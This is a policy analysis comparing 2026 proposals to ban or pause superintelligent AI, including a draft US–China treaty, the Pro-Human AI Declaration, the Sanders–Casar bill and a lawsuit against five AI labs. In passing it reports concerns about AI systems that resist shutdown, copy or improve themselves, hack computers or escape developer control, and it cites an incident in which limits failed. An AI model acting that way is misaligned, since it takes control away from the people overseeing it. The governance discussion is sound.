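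The separate limit for existing models covers their further training, which a ban on new models would miss. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the parameters of many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them. Governments could still prevent large-scale further training.

Governments would enforce the limits mainly through control of chips. Each of the 16 H100 chips that an owner could keep unmonitored performs at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so together they would take

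10^22 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the level at which a training run needs approval. Reaching the absolute limit of 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or two years, even if the chips ran perfectly the whole time. Someone could try to link several small clusters, so the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they work together or if fast connections join them.

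For a training run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods from an approved list, so that nobody could benefit from forbidden research. This would reassure each country about the other, but it would also let a Chinese official stop an American company's project that was well below the current frontier, or an American official stop a Chinese one.

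The agreement would be much harder to loosen than the book's treaty, under which six votes could be enough to raise the limit. The United States and China, the Executive Council's two initial members, can each veto changes that the technical body proposes, and both must agree to any amendment. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold alone, but only for thirty days. Requiring both countries' consent protects the ban against commercial pressure in one country, but not against a shared decision by the two governments to race ahead.

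The requirement for consensus also weakens inspections. Members could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would first have to approve it by consensus. Under the rule as written, China and the United States, the two countries that most need to check on each other, could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence agencies to fill this gap. They also propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which could work well because a secret project would need skilled people, some of whom might be afraid of what they were building.

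Ordinary enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If there were credible evidence that a country or company was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. They could do this even to countries that had never joined. Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes in 2023, and this draft adds some restraints. Force must be proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must publicly explain what would make it stop attacking and may not annex territory. The members also agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues put the threat of force in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. This may be true against a small country, but if the United States believed that China was cheating, a promise not to retaliate would offer little protection against war between two nuclear powers.

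The draft differs most from FLI's statement in how the ban would end. FLI required the agreement of scientists and the public, but the draft's articles on revision and duration contain no scientific test and do not make public consent a condition for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might wait for an established consensus about methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The agreement itself lasts indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and the United States and China can amend it whenever both agree.

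The proposed global project also comes close to the authorised monopoly that Ball predicted. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects such a superintelligence, but it is weaker within their own argument, since they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence obey anyone. Their main reason for accepting the risk of government abuse is still the risk of extinction.

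They expect the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough, and that leaders could shorten a long halt if the problem proved easier than expected. They doubt that AI could make a short pause sufficient by doing the alignment research itself, because it would have to be capable enough to solve the problem while still being aligned, or at least controllable, before anyone had solved it.

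A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave so it could race to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

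Scher and colleagues, who presented the agreement at an AI safety conference in 2026, do not expect governments to adopt it soon. They describe a gradual route that could begin with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They think the full agreement would probably have been enough if governments had adopted it in 2025. Each year of delay makes it harder to enforce, because there are more chips to find and better algorithms can do more with each chip.

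## How the demands were worded in 2026

In March 2026 PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute (FLI), 2026), which includes a call for a ban on superintelligence among its 33 principles. Most of the principles concern other matters, such as children, privacy, monopolies and legal liability. A coalition drafted them in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration's website lists about forty endorsing organisations, including ControlAI, FLI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

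PauseAI could sign without giving up its own demand. Signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, and a group that wants to stop all frontier training can treat a ban on superintelligence as a first step.

### A looser condition for lifting the ban

The clause on superintelligence closely follows FLI's statement of October 2025, but two small changes make the ban easier to end. That statement called for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The 2026 clause prohibits development "until" they agree that it "can be done" safely and controllably. Both texts also require strong public buy-in.

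With "can", the condition depends only on the science and no longer on whether every developer would use a safe method. "Until" suggests that the ban ends once both conditions hold; the 2025 wording contained no such promise. Hardin mentions neither change, so the drafters may just have wanted a smoother sentence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69% agreed with the clause in a poll on the principles.

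Another principle partly makes up for the looser wording by requiring review before development for highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. An independent body with the power to prohibit these systems would do the review, so a careless company would still have to pass it after the general ban ended.

The declaration's strictest ban comes under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", where the coalition wrote that nobody may design AI systems so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This ban is stricter than the one on superintelligence because it has no condition for being lifted and covers far weaker systems.

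### Banning AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build something better still. FLI made it a main target in September 2026, when world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations General Assembly. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), FLI's response of 24 September, Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to introduce four measures immediately:

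- licences that force companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe;
- liability for AI companies, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement";
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

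FLI put "superintelligence race" in the headline, but Aguirre's four measures mention neither superintelligence nor a prohibition. They could still stop more work than the 2025 statement would. If no company can guarantee that its next model is controllable, none would get a licence to develop it, and frontier training would stop. Max Tegmark had counted on the same mechanism in 2023. Aguirre did not define a guarantee, so the strictness of the rule depends on what a regulator accepts as one.

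Four days later, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, published a milder demand under a headline about pressing companies to "immediately limit the use" of recursive self-improvement. This would restrict only how a lab uses the models it has. Aguirre's wording, which called for halting the development of the capability, could cover ordinary work on better programming models, because a model that can do AI research has the capability whether or not anyone uses it that way.

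Other 2026 texts also differ on this point. The declaration bans designing AI that can improve itself autonomously. A lawsuit filed in November seeks a court order to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research towards more capable ones. A lab could comply with such an order and still let a model write code for an experiment that a person had designed. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a model proposes a hundred experiments and an engineer approves them all with little scrutiny.

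### Restrictions on today's frontier

The bill that Sanders and Casar published on 23 September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI can already deceive people, so a strict regulator could apply the permanent ban to models already on sale, while the pause affects only further development.

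The sponsors may not intend this. In Sanders and Casar's own summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. That suggests a developer could keep a model with a precursor characteristic after fixing it.

Descriptions of the bill also differ on whether it bans AGI. Under the sponsors' "match or exceed" definition it does, and the ban also covers AI that a developer could easily modify to reach that level. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability, which would leave out AI that only equals it. Donald Trump added to the confusion that week by telling the General Assembly he would call all AI "superintelligence".

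Four nonprofits filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Three of them, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, also endorsed the declaration. The fourth is the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Together they asked for an order with two parts, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, and EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026):

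- the companies may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the day of the complaint;
- AI systems may not autonomously conduct or direct research and development aimed at more capable systems.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) repeats Reuters's description of the request as an order against further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That description is slightly too broad, because the companies could keep selling those products and make them cheaper or faster, as long as they did not make them more capable.

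The first part of the order, like FLI's 2023 limit of "more powerful than GPT-4", refers to existing systems. But FLI set the same limit for every lab, which would have held back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. "Their most capable systems" seems to set a separate limit for each company, so the companies that were behind on 12 November would have to stay behind. The court would have to decide whether unreleased models count, and how to judge a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at law than the existing ones.

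The legal argument rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: developing AGI or superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident of July. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not understand their systems well enough to control them.

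Hetzscholdt objects that people also use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict completely, because they can monitor and limit the risks. This is a fair reply to the argument from poor understanding alone, but a weaker one to the July incident, in which the limits failed.

The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the plaintiffs, had been more cautious seven weeks earlier. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised them but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". The order the group then requested would stop the five companies at their current level, which is at least as strict for them in the short run as the bill's pause. The group may have changed its mind as more incidents came to light, or it may have asked a court for more than it expects to get.

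### When the restraints start and end

In his TIME essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI urged governments to act immediately "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The essay appeared on the same day as the Sanders–Casar bill. A warning shot is an accident bad enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. Miotti's argument counts against any plan whose restrictions start only when something goes wrong or a test finds danger. It is less helpful for deciding what a regulator should restrict on the first day, when no superintelligence exists.

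The table compares the main 2026 demands on the five points that determine what a restraint does. PauseAI's row combines its 2026 requests with the terms of its earlier treaty proposal.

| Demand | Restricts | Starts | Ends | Binds | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March | Superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | Not stated |
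| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | No date in the summary | Never | Any person or entity | Congress, by changing the law |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Advanced AI development | No date in the summary | When a new department has set rules | AI developers | The new department |
| FLI at the UN, September | The most dangerous capabilities | Immediately | Not stated | Companies, through every country's laws | Not stated |
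| Lawsuit, November | Systems beyond each company's best | When a judge grants the order | No end reported | Five AI developers | The court |
| PauseAI | The most powerful general AI | As soon as states agree | When people know how to build it safely | All states | An international agency |

None of these demands has an end date. The fixed periods of late 2026 come from a company, Anthropic: a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run, and a 14-day wait before it would use a stronger model to help build another.

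Unusually, the bill's pause ends once a department exists and has issued rules. Anyone can check that condition, unlike a scientific consensus, but a government can meet it without making AI any safer. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by appointing a friendly head of department and approving a few weak rules, while one who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the post empty. The data centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March has the same weakness, since it would end when Congress passed safety legislation.

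According to Bot Mutiny, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a similar demand in September, when he asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. That left the decision to resume with OpenAI, whereas Florida wanted it to depend on outside oversight.

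In 2023 FLI addressed its letter to the labs and hoped they would agree to stop together. Campaigners in 2026 mostly turned to governments and courts. An agreement among companies now also carries a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that suit succeeded, labs that wanted to pause together would probably need the government to order or authorise the pause.

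National laws do not cover foreign competitors. The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence development elsewhere, but its domestic rules would apply whether or not other countries agreed. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. PauseAI's demand avoids this objection, but only by requiring the United States and China to agree first.

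### Why PauseAI still calls for a pause

PauseAI still explicitly asks governments for a pause. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, suggested that Trump negotiate a "pause treaty" with Xi Jinping and that Britain convene a summit for one. He said other governments should act within their own borders and press the United States to join. He told supporters they had days, rather than weeks or months, to use the sudden public interest in AI safety.

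PauseAI's reasons for wanting a pause still centre on superintelligence. Its guide for spokespeople tells them to start with what people can already see, such as AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff, and then to explain that far stronger systems are coming, that superintelligence may be less than ten years away, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. An activist campaigning for ControlAI's ban could follow this guidance almost unchanged.

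Besides citing the simplicity of the word "pause", Fournes argued that a precise demand makes a movement harder for hostile politicians to take over, because its members can tell when somebody has changed it. This is a good reason for precision, but "pause" alone is not very precise. OpenAI's halt and Anthropic's six-week delay are both pauses in the ordinary sense, and a politician could offer something equally brief and claim to have met the demand. The protection comes from the rest of what Fournes wants, a binding international treaty with inspection and enforcement.

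Fournes also thought public support would help keep a restriction in force, because if one leader imposes a ban without it, the next can remove the ban overnight. This argument applies equally to a pause and a permanent prohibition, since either is easy to repeal if few people support it. He expected a large movement to help with other policies too, such as red lines or an international AI agency, and was content to let policy groups present the demand to officials in other words.

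### When a ban restricts the same work as a pause

Mowshowitz expected in 2025 that a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. Whether he is right depends on how far away superintelligence is and how cautious the regulator is.

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in T years if labs carried on as now. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, grows by a factor of g each year. The regulator does not know exactly how much effective compute would produce superintelligence, so it sets the limit at a fraction 1/m of its best estimate. The largest training runs then reach the limit after

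T − (ln m / ln g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute a further factor of three, g is 12.

| Superintelligence expected in | Limit 10 times below the estimate | 100 times below | 1,000 times below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.1 years | 8.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 5 years | 4.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.1 years | Already over the limit |

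Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years can support the ban and still expect labs to work freely for at least seven of those years. With a two-year forecast and a limit 100 times below the estimate, the ban would stop the largest runs in about two months, only slightly later than a pause on frontier training would. The model assumes that progress stays steady and depends mainly on compute. If AI speeds up AI research, g rises and a given margin gives less time.

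In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. By this he means, roughly, an AI that can do the mental work people typically can. This is well short of superintelligence, so his forecast does not by itself refute Mowshowitz. But Scher and colleagues think an AI that automated AI research could lead to much stronger systems within months or a few years. If both views are right, superintelligence could arrive within the "next few years" that Mowshowitz had in mind, and a cautious regulator would have to restrict frontier training almost at once. If the step from Minimal AGI to superintelligence takes another decade, it would still be years before the ban restricted labs.

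Depending on how a ban defines its target, it can require developers to stop some current work even if superintelligence were certain to be twenty years away. Existing models already used more compute than MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP allows. The bill's rule on precursors and a halt to recursive self-improvement could also apply now, because they restrict things that AI can already do or that labs want it to do soon.

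A ban and a pause can stop the same training run but differ in whether it can later resume. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer whose project was paused could apply to resume once the new department had its rules in place, but a project the department classed as superintelligence could never resume. Both sides would therefore have a strong reason to fight over the classification. Under the sponsors' definition, even an AI that only matched people at a broad range of tasks would count as superintelligence and be permanently banned.
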